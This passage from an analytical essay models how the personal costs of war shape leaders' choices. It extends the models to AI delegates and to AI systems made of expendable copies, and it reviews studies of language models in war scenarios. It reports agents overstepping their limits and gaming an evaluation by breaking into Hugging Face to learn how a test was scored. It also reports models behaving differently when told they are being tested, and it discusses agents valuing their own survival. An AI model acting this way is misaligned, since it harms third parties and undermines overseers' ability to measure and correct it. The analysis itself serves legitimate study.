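Germany in the First World War was one of Goemans's main examples. As victory became less likely, its leaders demanded more from a settlement. Goemans argued that they needed large gains to compensate the population for the war, because the regime might not survive the peace without them.

The effect of punishing a leader for losing a war depends on whether he can escape the punishment by making a deal. Suppose a leader already at war has a 0.3 chance of winning the whole prize and puts the cost of further fighting at 0.1 of the prize's value. He would accept any settlement that gives him more than 0.2 of the prize. His opponent puts the cost at the same amount and would concede up to 0.4, so they can make peace.

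Now suppose he will go to prison if his army is defeated, which he minds as much as losing the whole prize. Fighting on is then worth 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.5 to him. If a settlement would keep him out of prison, he would rather give up everything than continue. But if making concessions would also send him to prison, a settlement that gives him x is worth only x − 1, and he will refuse anything below 0.5. His opponent will not concede that much, so the war continues, even though both sides agree about the odds and neither enjoys fighting.

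If a leader's chance of winning is p and the penalty for losing is L, the penalty lowers the share he demands in a settlement by (1 − p)L when settling is safe for him, and raises it by pL when settling brings the same punishment as defeat. A penalty for starting a war, whatever the outcome, would make him more willing to settle beforehand. Once the war had begun, he could no longer avoid that penalty by stopping, so only a cost that grew as the fighting went on would give him a reason to stop.

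*Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (Debs and Goemans, 2010) models how wars start. In the model, leaders are more willing to make concessions when the outcome of a dispute has little effect on whether they stay in office, and when losing office is not dangerous. Debs and Goemans found that this helped predict which types of non-democratic government became involved in wars. It also suggests that democratic leaders can make peace more easily partly because they have less to lose personally from a bad deal. That is almost the reverse of the idea that leaders keep the peace because war would hurt them. However, countries where leaders can leave office safely also tend to be stable in other ways, which may make war less likely.

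Family ties can create a cost of fighting that does not depend on who wins. McGuirk and colleagues cite Benzell and Cooke's finding that kinship between monarchs helped make European wars less frequent. A king at war with his cousin's country may dislike the war even if he is winning it.

### What the democratic peace can show

Democracies rarely fight each other, and many people cite this pattern, called the democratic peace, as evidence for Kant's argument that citizens who would bear the burdens of a war are reluctant to start one. It is much less clear whether democracies are more peaceful in general, and they have fought many wars against countries that were not democratic. If the burden on citizens were the whole explanation, democracies should be reluctant to fight any country.

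Margulies made a similar point about conscription. He knew of only one study in which conscription reduced the risk of starting a war, and it found this effect only when both countries had conscription. He thought that such countries might be deterring each other, because a draft suggests that a country is willing to endure a long war. If the effect came from voters' fear for their sons, those voters would have been just as reluctant to fight a country with a volunteer army.

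Democracies also differ from other countries in more than who bears the burden of a war. They tend to be richer and to trade more with each other, and their public debates may help other governments judge what they will do. Before 1945, few democracies existed that could have fought each other, and afterward many were allies against the Soviet Union. The lack of wars between democracies is consistent with both Jackson and Morelli's explanation, based on leaders' incentives, and Debs and Goemans's account of what happens to leaders who lose office. It cannot by itself show which of these factors matters most.

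### From politicians to machines

Only the study of Congress isolates how decision-makers' own costs affect their real decisions, and those decisions were about conscription. The survey experiments also varied costs at random, but respondents judged imaginary wars they had no power to start. The evidence on veterans, drafts, credit and the fates of leaders comes from real conflicts, but it shows only that these factors are correlated with war or peace. It is therefore reasonable to think that people are more willing to support force when others bear the costs, but nobody has measured how many more wars this causes.

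It is harder to say what would happen if an AI agent made the decision. Members of Congress with draft-age sons already cared about their children, so the draft made them afraid without anyone telling them to be. An AI agent has no child to lose and no obvious counterpart to a parent's fear or the grief of a soldier's family. Its designers would have to decide which losses it should count and make sure that it counted them. If they succeeded, it might be more consistent than people are, since it would have no reason to give casualties less weight during a football tournament.

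AI agents have no close counterpart to re-election either, although an operator could threaten to shut down or replace an agent that lost a war. The threat would affect only an agent that minded being shut down or replaced. If such an agent expected the same treatment for accepting a poor settlement, it would have the same reason to keep fighting as a leader who expects prison for either outcome.

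## Delegated AI agents: suffering a cost and giving it weight

An AI agent that decides whether a government goes to war usually has nothing of its own to lose, so it might choose war as readily as Kant's ruler does. Whether it does depends on the aims that its designers and operators give it, because an agent can give weight to losses that it never suffers and ignore losses that it does suffer.

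### Four delegates

Two governments, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. As in the earlier examples, A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war that would cost each side 0.2. A's government lets an AI agent accept or refuse settlements on its behalf. B's government counts its own losses in full, so it will concede up to 0.8 of the prize.

Suppose A's government tells the agent to get the best result for the country after subtracting everything the country would lose by fighting. The agent then values war at 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 and accepts any share above that. Whether or not the agent itself would suffer, its k is 0.2, the same as that of a government that suffers and counts every loss.

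Now suppose the government tells the agent only to win. If winning means getting as large a share of the prize as possible, the agent has a k of zero and insists on at least 0.6, which B would still concede. But if winning means taking the whole prize, the agent treats every compromise as a failure. It fights, because war has a 0.6 chance of success and a settlement at 0.79 has none. Its k is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, even though nobody gave it a preference for fighting. The negative k comes from a badly worded order, which made any share short of the whole prize worthless to the agent.

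An agent could also have something to lose and not care. Imagine that it runs on computers at a military base, and that a war has a 0.3 chance of destroying it for good. If the agent gives no weight to its own survival, this danger does not change which settlements it accepts. (The loss of the computers themselves is part of A's 0.2, so an agent that counts A's losses has already counted it.) If the designers had instead made the agent value its survival as much as the whole prize, war would be worth 0.3 less to it, and it would accept anything above 0.1. That makes war less likely, but the agent would then accept settlements that are worse for A than fighting, such as 0.15, which A's government would reject. The members of Congress with draft-age sons were in a similar position when conscription was popular and their caution lost them votes.

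Finally, A's ruler might be shielded from the war and count only a tenth of its cost, while his agent does exactly what he wants. The agent then insists on at least 0.58, as he would. Making the agent more obedient would not help A's citizens, because it already obeys him. If the ruler also expected to profit privately from the war, a faithful agent would pursue that profit too, and its k could be negative. A human subordinate might be less useful to such a ruler than a perfectly obedient agent, because officers and officials have families in the country and may delay or refuse an order that would ruin it.

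In all four cases, what the agent suffers changes the decision only if the agent gives it weight. The losses of war therefore do little to deter an AI delegate when its aims leave them out, or when it serves someone who discounts them. It is wrong to say that they fail to deter the delegate simply because it suffers none of them.

### What the instructions leave out

An AI agent lacks the fear that made politicians protect their sons, so it may give no weight to a loss that its designers forget. A general ordered to take a province understands without being told that he should not lose the capital in exchange, because he and the people who gave the order live there.

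The comparison with human leaders is weak for an agent that follows clear instructions to count its country's losses, but stronger when the instructions omit those losses. An agent with such an omission in its instructions may even be worse than a ruler shielded from the costs of conflict, who will usually care about some of the damage.

Many failures would fall between these extremes. Suppose that A's cost of 0.2 consists of 0.05 in lost equipment, 0.05 in soldiers' deaths and 0.1 in damage to civilians and the economy. An agent that counts only military losses has a k of 0.1. Another agent might count every kind of loss but underestimate the total. If it expects the war to cost 0.05 instead of 0.2, its k is 0.05.

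It still matters who suffers the losses, because people write the agent's instructions. A government that will suffer for an agent's mistakes has much more reason to check that the agent counts the right losses than a ruler who will not. Such a ruler may prefer an agent that leaves some losses out, and might also leave them out to make the agent a tougher negotiator. Rules on liability would therefore have to apply to the people behind the agent.

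### Agents that only advise

A government could try to avoid these problems by letting the agent advise while a human decides. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. It adds that language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, may still shape the assessments and options that reach those humans.

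*War as an Internal Information Problem* (Davis, 2021), a preliminary draft, models how a biased adviser can cause a war that the leader does not want. The leader of country A makes B a single offer, and they go to war if B rejects it. A's intelligence agency knows whether A's military strength is high, medium or low, but the leader does not. The leader has the same incentives as her country. The agency counts the cost of war in full but puts extra weight on victory, so it has a political bias above 1.

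Suppose that A would win 75% of the time if its strength is high, 50% if medium and never if low, and that war costs each side 0.1. B knows A's strength, so it accepts any offer of at least what it expects from war, which is 0.15 if A's strength is high, 0.4 if medium and 0.9 if low. A leader who also knew A's strength would offer exactly this and keep the rest, so there would be no war.

Now suppose the agency has a bias of 2. If A's strength is medium, a truthful report leads to a settlement in which A keeps 0.6. The agency values war at 2 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.9, so it prefers war. It can cause one by reporting that A's strength is high. If the leader believes this, she offers B only 0.15 and B refuses. If A's strength is low, the agency tells the truth, because it does not want a war that A is certain to lose.

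The leader understands all this, so she can infer from a report of high strength only that A is not weak. If high and medium strength are equally likely, offering 0.4 lets her keep 0.6 for certain. If she offers 0.15, she keeps 0.85 if A is strong, but gets a war worth 0.4 to her if A has medium strength. The lower offer gives her 0.625 on average, so she makes it, and half the time there is a war. With an honest agency, she would have received 0.725 on average and never had to fight.

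Davis found that if the agency has no bias, there is an equilibrium in which it always tells the truth and peace always follows. The result builds on work by the economists Crawford and Sobel, who showed that when claims carry no penalty and can't be verified, an adviser conveys less information the further its aims are from the listener's. Davis acknowledged that a leader would rarely know less about her own army than the enemy does, but he assumed this to show that a leader's ignorance of her own army is enough to cause a war, even when neither leader is mistaken about the other country.

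An AI adviser that ignored the costs of war but had no extra desire for victory would behave differently from Davis's agency. If A's strength were medium, the adviser would value war at 0.5, less than the 0.6 that A keeps in the settlement, so it would tell the truth. The settlement is attractive because A makes the offer and keeps everything saved by avoiding war. If B made the offer, B could leave A with as little as 0.4. This adviser would then prefer war and could gain by exaggerating A's strength. An adviser trained to value only complete victory would be dangerous in both cases because it would place no value on a settlement.

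Leaders can respond to a biased adviser by not listening. Davis speculated that Donald Trump may have had strategic reasons for ignoring briefings during his first term, since many of his officials did not share his aims and some tried to control which information he saw. One adviser took documents from Trump's desk to stop him from leaving trade deals. But a leader who ignores her advisers does not learn what they know, which also makes miscalculation more likely. She would do better if she could verify an adviser's report or, if an AI system wrote it, inspect that system's aims.

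### What people ask machines to do

If the agent's decision depends on its instructions, it matters how people instruct machines. Researchers can't experiment with real wars, but they have studied delegation in games played for small amounts of money.

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people instructed machine agents to do tasks in which cheating paid. They asked for more cheating when they could get the machine to cheat without telling it precisely what to do. Something similar could happen in war. A commander who would never write "ignore civilian deaths" might be willing to write "take the port by Friday", and an agent that followed that order literally would ignore civilian deaths anyway. But accepting deaths is very different from cheating in a paid task, and people may be more careful when the stakes are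 higher.

Part of the effect may come from delegation itself, whether the delegate is a person or an AI. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, by Fernández Domingos and colleagues, cites an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber that used a version of the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to give another. When people could appoint another person to decide for them, they tended to choose whoever would give the least, and donations fell.

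Machines also change how the other side behaves. A survey by March of more than 90 experiments found that people tend to be more selfish when some of the players are computers. In an experiment by Cohn and colleagues, people cheated about three times as much when they interacted with a machine instead of a person. If governments behave the same way, B might bluff more or honour fewer promises when it negotiates with A's agent than with A's ambassador. That could cause a war even if the agent counts all of A's losses.

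Fernández Domingos and colleagues found an effect in the opposite direction. Delegating to artificial agents made people's behaviour more prosocial in a collective-risk dilemma, a game in which group members must contribute enough to avert a danger they all face. This result may differ from that of the cheating experiment because players in a collective-risk game themselves lose if the danger is not averted, so even selfish players have a reason to account for that loss in their instructions. The two games also differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. If this explanation is right, delegation is more harmful where the losses fall on people the principal does not care about, as they do for a shielded ruler.

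Other people's disapproval could give a principal a reason to be careful, but players in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* suffered no visible penalty for choosing to delegate to a language model. Participants treated the model about equally well whether another player had chosen to delegate to it or it had taken over at random, scoring 0.53 and 0.55 respectively on an index of prosocial behaviour, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

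*Hiding Behind Machines* examined blame more directly. Participants could delegate a task either to another participant or to an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the human participants did, so the delegates differed only in being human or artificial. The paper concluded that artificial agents may help people evade punishment. For a leader who fears losing office over a failed war, blame is part of the personal cost of fighting. If voters blamed him less for a war that an AI agent had started, his own k would fall, and so would the k of any agent that faithfully served him.

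In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how their test was scored. Hugging Face had to deal with an intrusion it had done nothing to invite. OpenAI also bore a cost, because it later paused some of its model training for two weeks, but the agents bore none. Even a cost that fell on the agents afterwards could have restrained them only if they had given it weight before they acted.

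### How language models weigh the costs of war

An operator who tells a language model to act as a national leader, without saying how much each loss should count, relies on whatever weighting the model learned in training. Researchers can estimate this weighting by changing one feature of a crisis at a time and seeing how the model's answer changes. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) did this with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones. He wrote five scenarios that resembled recent wars, including a pre-emptive attack, a humanitarian intervention and the defence of an ally. Each had seven features that could be high or low, such as the odds of victory and the expected number of deaths. He ran every combination 100 times, for a total of 64,000 trials, and each time asked the model to rate its willingness to invade from 0 to 100.

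The average score was about 35. High domestic support raised it by 26 points and good odds of victory by 23. International condemnation lowered it by 9 points, heavy military casualties by 8, a severe economic shock by 7 and heavy civilian casualties by 6. Chupilkin found it worrying that the costs mattered less than support and victory, and that civilian deaths mattered least.

These numbers depend partly on how much he changed each feature. Good odds meant at least a 70% chance of victory, and poor odds meant at most 30%. Heavy military casualties meant at least 10,000 dead, compared with at most 1,000. For civilians, the comparison was between at least 10,000 dead and at most 5,000, so the smaller effect of civilian deaths may simply reflect the smaller change.

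The costs can be put on the same scale as the prize. If 40 percentage points in the odds of victory are worth 23 points of willingness, the whole prize is worth about 57 points. By this rough estimate, GPT-4o mini treated the extra military deaths as a loss of about 0.13 of the prize, and the deaths and economic shock together as a loss of about 0.25, which is more than the cost of 0.2 in the running example. The model gave weight to these losses even though it had no soldiers or economy to lose.

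In these scenarios, it also gave some weight to the deaths of civilians in the country under attack. A's total cost of war does not include those deaths, because A's side does not suffer them. A delegate that counts them can have a higher k than a government that counts only its own losses, and so be more willing to settle.

Costs lowered the model's score more when domestic support was high. Heavy military casualties then reduced it by 10 points, compared with 5 when support was low. Chupilkin contrasted this with the common view that leaders can disregard casualties when the public is behind them. He attributed the result to low support already pushing the score towards zero, which leaves less room for costs to lower it further.

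He repeated one scenario with four other models, and the results varied more than his description of them as remarkably consistent suggests. The average score ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became less willing to invade when the odds of victory improved, and Claude 3 Haiku reacted more to civilian casualties than to the odds. An operator who switched models could therefore unintentionally change the country's willingness to fight.

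#### Newer models

*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) reports a similar experiment on 20 newer models from 13 developers, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. But it used one scenario, a full-scale war to force another government to change its policy, and five features, each described only as "low" or "high". The models' average willingness to start the war was 21 out of 100.

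The chance of success was the most important feature for 17 of the 20 models, and civilian victims for the other three. A high chance of success raised willingness by 1.14 standard deviations (a measure of how much a model's answers typically vary), and high domestic support raised it by 0.60. High civilian victims lowered it by 0.81, high military victims by 0.33 and a high economic cost by 0.29. Civilian victims mattered much more, relative to the other costs, than they had for GPT-4o mini. Newer models might give civilian victims more weight, or the difference might only reflect the wording, if models treat "high" as worse than 10,000.

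The main purpose of the experiment was to test the effect of adding one sentence to the start of the prompt, "You are tested for alignment with human values". Willingness to start the war fell for every model, and the average dropped from 21 to 7. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview went from 27 to almost zero. Civilian victims became the most important feature for 12 of the models.

The models had not clearly become more concerned about civilians, though. On average, the weight on civilian victims hardly changed, while the weights on success and domestic support fell sharply. The weights on military victims and economic costs also fell. Chupilkin concluded only that the models' behaviour changed when they learned what the test was about, not that they were being deceptive. This is a serious problem for measuring an agent's reluctance to fight, because an agent that was very reluctant in a government's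 test could be much more willing once deployed.

#### Simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash bargain with an opponent rather than rate a war from 0 to 100. The models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, each lasting many turns. On every turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

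Eight of the options were concessions or withdrawals, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was to return all its forces to their positions before the crisis, which accounted for about 7% of choices. By Payne's count, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Strategic nuclear war, meaning an attack on the other side's capital and population centres, occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and a random accident built into the simulation escalated it.

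The rules of the game explain some of the language models' apparent unwillingness to settle. Whichever side took the more aggressive action gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. The simulation also tracked the damage to each side's armed forces, but kept no running count of dead civilians or ruined cities. A model that played to win thus had little reason within the game to give weight to most of what a real nuclear war would destroy. The two sides also could not sign an agreement to divide the territory. Each could only make a concession and hope that the other did not exploit it. The games therefore provide little evidence about whether the same models would turn down a binding settlement that was better than war.

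GPT-5.2's behavior under deadlines fits the case of the agent told only to win. In games without a deadline, it was so restrained that it lost all four of its matches against the other models. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight, and its highest level of escalation in a typical game rose from moving tactical nuclear weapons forward to threatening the enemy's cities. In one deadline scenario, whoever held more territory after 15 turns would get an entire mineral concession and the other side would get nothing. Finishing slightly behind was as bad as losing everything, so a side that was behind had little to lose from a large gamble. Payne cautioned that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so he could not isolate the effect of the deadline.

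GPT-5.2 seemed to give weight to some losses that the score left out. When it chose to use several nuclear weapons in one game, it described the strikes as "strictly limited to military targets", whereas Gemini threatened to attack population centres. Payne thought OpenAI's training might explain GPT-5.2's restraint, although he could not confirm this from outside the company. If he is right, training can make a model give weight to losses that its instructions never mention, at least until the pressure to win becomes strong enough.

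Payne also suggested that the models may have used nuclear weapons so readily because they lack fear. Kennedy and Khrushchev were frightened during the Cuban Missile Crisis, and horror at Hiroshima may have helped prevent nuclear war since. On this view, people weigh the cost of nuclear war properly because they can imagine suffering it. But Payne said it is also possible that the human record is too short to show how leaders would behave under enough pressure. His simulation had no human players for comparison.

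#### The nuclear benchmark

Jensen and colleagues tested eight models on 151 expert-written scenarios about nuclear policy. They asked every version of every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. Half of the scenarios were about escalation. In these, the model had to advise a named country to do nothing further, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons.

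The models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of their answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. They recommended nuclear threats much more often. The share of answers involving a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. This is far less aggressive than the behaviour in Payne's games. The task may explain the difference, since the models here advised on a single decision, had no opponent to beat, and could always recommend "no escalation".

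The same model often gave different answers to the same question. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. A language model may therefore not have one fixed k. Suppose A's agent counts the full cost of war three times out of four and ignores it the fourth. It will usually accept 0.4 but will sometimes insist on 0.6. If B offers 0.5, which both countries would prefer to war, there is still a one in four chance of fighting.

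The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. On average, the models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% of the time for the United States, in otherwise identical scenarios. Jensen and colleagues did not call this a bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and some of the differences in the answers may be appropriate. Three of the eight models became significantly more likely to choose a nuclear option when told that their country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. The largest increase was 8 percentage points, for DeepSeek.

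### The missing experiment

None of these four studies varied how much of the cost of war the decision-maker would bear. Chupilkin changed the size of the losses in both of his experiments, but he never told the model whether they would fall on the leader, the leader's supporters or the population at large. Jensen and colleagues changed the country and the danger it faced. Payne came closest, with a scenario in which losing means prison or execution for the country's leaders. But that scenario also had a deadline and an enemy determined to overthrow the government, so its results do not isolate the effect of the personal threat.

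A suitable experiment would keep the odds, the prize and the total losses the same and vary who suffers the losses. In some versions the leader's own children would be among the soldiers, and in others the leader would be safe abroad. Separate versions would instruct the model to count every citizen's losses equally, to count only the leader's, or simply to win. If a model clearly instructed to count everyone's losses equally does so, moving the leader's children out of danger should not change its decision.

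With vaguer instructions, the result is harder to predict. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many leaders who fear for their families and many who send others to die while staying safe themselves. A model playing a leader might imitate them and be more willing to fight when the leader is safe, even though the leader's safety doesn't affect the model's own. Its designers would then have recreated the old problem of rulers shielded from the costs of war, without telling the model to ignore those costs.

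## Expendable copies and indifference to physical damage

An AI delegate that ignores the costs of war leaves them to the country it serves. An AI system that fights on its own behalf may have no country, and it may be able to replace most of what it loses. Kant's ruler has a low k because other people bear the costs of his wars. A system made of replaceable copies may also have a low c, because a war destroys little that anyone on its side would miss, though the other side can still suffer terribly.

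### What it costs to lose a copy

Training gives an AI model its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. An operator can store the weights in several places and run as many copies of the model as the available computers allow.

Losing one copy can therefore matter little, but only if its replacement has the same aims and the copy that decides whether to fight has no special concern for itself. Copies that learn while they run can develop different aims, and one that has spent a month negotiating with the enemy might no longer want quite what the others want. Self-concern also changes the decision to fight. Suppose that a copy in charge of a port has a 0.9 chance of being destroyed in a battle for a prize worth 1, and that it values its own survival at 0.3. The battle then carries an additional expected loss of 0.27 for that copy, however many backups exist.

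The economist Robin Hanson explored this attitude in *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes a future economy of "ems", human minds copied into software. Many ems are short-lived copies called spurs, which do a few hours' work and then end or retire. Hanson thought ems might regard the end of a spur as more like forgetting an afternoon than like dying. An em pilot might make 1,000 copies of himself in the morning, expecting to lose them all in battle by evening. Copies who shared Hanson's view would expect to lose only a day's memories. But because they have human minds, a copy could decide at noon that it wanted to live and surrender for that reason, which an AI system that had never feared its own end would not have.

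Destroying a copy causes losses even if the copy accepts its own end. The operator has to pay for a new computer or drone and the electricity to run it. Anything the copy learned after its last backup disappears. The copy may also have held a position that its replacement cannot simply take over, such as hidden access to an enemy's network that took three months to gain. If no stored weights or other copies remain, the whole system is lost.

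Suppose side A is an AI system with 1,000 running copies, and it expects a war over a prize worth 1 to destroy 900 of them. Losing 90% of the army would be a catastrophe for most countries, but A can replace the copies and their computers for 0.01. If it loses nothing else, its k is 0.01, and with a 0.6 chance of winning it will accept any settlement worth more than 0.59.

If B is a government with a k of 0.2, it will concede up to 0.8, so many deals would suit both sides. If B is another system of the same kind, it will concede only 0.61. Two such systems can settle only if A's estimate of its chance of winning is no more than 0.02 above B's estimate of that chance.

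However, the price of replacements may leave out the largest losses. While A has only 100 copies, it cannot guard everything else it owns. A 5% chance that someone else takes something worth 0.4 during those weeks adds 0.02 to A's cost of war. Suppose there is also a 2% chance that the enemy finds and destroys every stored copy of the weights, and that A values everything it could do after the war at five times the prize. That adds another 0.1, bringing A's k to 0.13, most of which comes from the small chance of losing the last copy. A system that is careless in a drone skirmish could therefore be cautious in a war that threatened its backups.

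### Public support for drone strikes

The closest evidence about expendable forces comes from drones, although humans still decide when to use them. Walsh and Schulzke (2018) pointed out in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* that an enemy could shoot down every American drone without killing anyone. They argued that nuclear weapons widen the bargaining range (the settlements both sides would prefer to war) by making war more destructive, while drones narrow it. The range narrows most when the enemy can neither shoot the drones down nor easily retaliate in another way.

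The loss of a machine also attracts less attention than the loss of a pilot. After the American pilot Scott O'Grady was shot down over Bosnia in 1995, he hid for six days before rescuers reached him, and his story became a major media event. The United States lost a Predator drone there that August, and few people seemed to care.

To find out whether drones make the public more willing to fight, Walsh and Schulzke showed Americans one of three versions of a news story about a planned attack on al Qaeda bases in Yemen. The attack would use drones, crewed aircraft that the militants were thought unable to hit, or paratroopers. Respondents rated their support from 1 to 7. The first sample was 1,000 adults representative of the US population, and the second was 1,202 people from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

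Many people supported every version of the attack. In the representative sample, people who read about paratroopers had 28% lower odds of giving it the strongest support than people who read about drones. The gap was somewhat larger in the other sample. Attacks by crewed aircraft were about as popular as drone attacks, which makes sense if people care about casualties, since neither put many Americans in danger.

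The respondents' predictions fit this explanation. They expected more American deaths from an attack by paratroopers, but they did not expect it to be less successful or to kill more civilians. Walsh and Schulzke doubted that differences of this size in support would decide whether the United States goes to war.

Even this modest effect may not come from the safety of drones. McDonald and Walsh repeated the study in three new experiments, but led respondents to believe that the weather had determined whether the attack used drones or ground troops. Support for drone and ground attacks then did not differ. Respondents in the original study may have been reacting to what the choice of weapon suggested about the conflict.

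A force that loses only machines can still do harm that voters care about. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes an earlier experiment that compared support for different military operations. The baseline was a drone strike that was likely to succeed and would kill no civilians or American soldiers. Other versions described a raid with about 25 American casualties, a drone strike that was likely to fail, and a drone strike that would kill civilians. The results suggested that civilian deaths might reduce support the most.

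Events in Pakistan are consistent with this. Walsh and Schulzke report that American drone strikes there rose from 4 in 2007 to 119 in 2010. During this period, the United States began to attack groups of armed men who behaved like militants, as well as leaders it could name. Strikes fell to 48 in 2012, as the United States tightened its rules and civilian deaths drew criticism in Pakistan. Drone pilots were equally safe in both years, so their safety cannot explain the fall. An AI system that loses only copies might show similar restraint, but only if it gave weight to the civilian deaths it caused or to other people's reactions.

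### How commanders respond to losing a drone

When the losses are replaceable machines, a fight could be easier to start but also easier to stop. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia did not visibly respond. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) used these incidents to introduce an experiment on whether drones limit retaliation.

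He recruited 28 people with military experience and divided them at random into seven teams. In each game, a fictional country called Katunia shot down an American reconnaissance plane over the territory of a US ally. For four teams, the plane was a Predator drone. For the other three, it was a crewed aircraft, and all four people on board died. The scenario was otherwise the same, and each team had half an hour to plan a response.

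All three teams that lost a crew proposed military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. Two of the three also sent forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. If three of the seven teams would have proposed strikes regardless of what they lost, the chance that they would be the three that lost a crew is 1 in 35, so the result is suggestive despite the small number of games. But every team was American and nobody played Katunia, so the games could not show whether a mild response would encourage another attack.

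Lin-Greenberg also gave a similar scenario to 158 US military officers. They chose from five responses, ranging from no action to an airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even one whose pilot survived.

The price of the aircraft does not seem to explain the difference. When Iran shot down a US Navy drone worth $130 million in 2019, President Trump stressed that nobody had been on board, and the United States responded with a cyber attack. In the wargames, a participant who had lost a drone said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." The teams that lost a crew did not mention what the aircraft had cost.

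The teams did not treat the drone as worthless, though. Most worried that the United States would look weak if it did nothing. They proposed diplomatic protests, shows of force and fighter escorts for future flights. Lin-Greenberg acknowledged that repeated losses could also provoke a stronger response, especially from a country with few drones to spare.

Milder retaliation may also encourage more attacks. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that leaders might be more willing to shoot down an opponent's drone than a crewed aircraft. MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, an article about his later book, reports his view that countries also use drones more readily in disputes because nobody is on board.

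Drones reduce the overall risk of war only if the lower risk per loss outweighs any increase in losses. Suppose a country flying crewed aircraft near a rival would lose two in ten years, and each loss would carry a 10% risk of war, for an average of 0.2 wars. If each drone loss carried a 1% risk, the country would have to lose 20 drones in the same period to face the same danger. Nobody has measured the real numbers.

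Drones were the only expendable part of the American forces in these games. The teams that lost one held back largely because retaliation might have started a war in which people would die. A system whose entire force consisted of replaceable copies would have little reason to avenge one of them, but also less reason to fear the war that retaliation might start. The wargames are therefore better evidence about governments that own some drones than about a system that could fight a whole war and lose little.

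### Whether cheap fighting makes threats credible

In *Cheap fights, credible threats* (2020), the political scientist Amy Zegart argued that a country with drones may be able to get what it wants without fighting, because it would lose little if it did fight. When carrying out a threat would bring heavy losses, an opponent may doubt the threat, or expect the other side to give up after a few months. A country that can keep armed drones overhead for years, with no pilots at risk, can more plausibly promise to keep fighting.

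Suppose that A has a 0.1 chance of winning a war for the whole prize, which is worth 1. If A would lose 0.2 by fighting, war is worth −0.1 to A and its threat to fight is a bluff. If A would lose only 0.01, war is worth 0.09 and B should take the threat seriously. B can avoid the war by conceding slightly more than 0.09. Lower losses from fighting thus let a weak side demand something it could not have demanded before, although they do not cause a war in this example. Lin-Greenberg cites a related argument by Lyall that cheap drones can tempt countries to reopen frozen conflicts.

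The opposing argument is that an inexpensive move gives little evidence of resolve. Suppose B does not know whether A is determined and values the prize at 1, or is half-hearted and values it at 0.1. B would concede half the prize if it thought A was determined. If moving an army to the border costs 0.2, a determined A gains 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, but a half-hearted A would lose 0.15, because half the prize is worth only 0.05 to it. B can conclude from the army's arrival that A is determined. If A can send drones for 0.01 instead, even a half-hearted A gains 0.04, so B learns nothing about A's resolve from their arrival.

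Both arguments can be right, because they concern different threats. Cheap drones make it credible that A will keep using them, but they are poor evidence that it will later send soldiers. In the wargames, some teams that had lost a drone planned more flights or shows of force to demonstrate American resolve, but nobody played Katunia, so there was no way to tell whether this would have worked.

A system that can fight every stage of a war with expendable copies largely avoids the problem of proving its resolve. Its opponent only has to believe that it would lose almost nothing by fighting, not that it wants the prize very much. If the system could fight with little to lose at first but would risk its last backup in a longer war, its early moves would again be weak evidence of how far it was prepared to go.

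### Why damage still matters to most AI systems

An AI system that places no value on buildings, land or human lives for their own sake can still lose resources when a war destroys them. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein credits Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom with the point that more power, autonomy and resources usually help an AI system pursue its goal, whatever that goal is.

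#### Aims that do not mention the physical world

A system that wants only to prove mathematical theorems might own 100 data centres and dispute control of another 20 with a government. War would destroy a museum, which the system would not mind, but it would also destroy 5 of the system's own data centres, whoever won. The system's k is the 5 it would lose divided by the 20 in dispute, or 0.25. This is higher than the 0.2 of the governments in the earlier examples, which also care about museums. If the war destroyed only the museum, the system's k would be zero.

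Goldstein suggests that AI systems might care more about access to information or control of the internet than about territory. But information has to be stored on computers, which need electricity. As long as AI systems depend on people to run power stations and make chips, an attack on a city can also harm an AI system that does not care about the people who live there. AI systems would depend less on people if robots could do that work.

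#### Short-horizon aims

Omohundro's point applies with less force to a system that cares only about the near future. An agent whose goal is to have as much money as possible by midnight would not care that a war would leave the power grid in ruins for the next ten years. If it could seize the money today and all the damage came later, its k would be zero.

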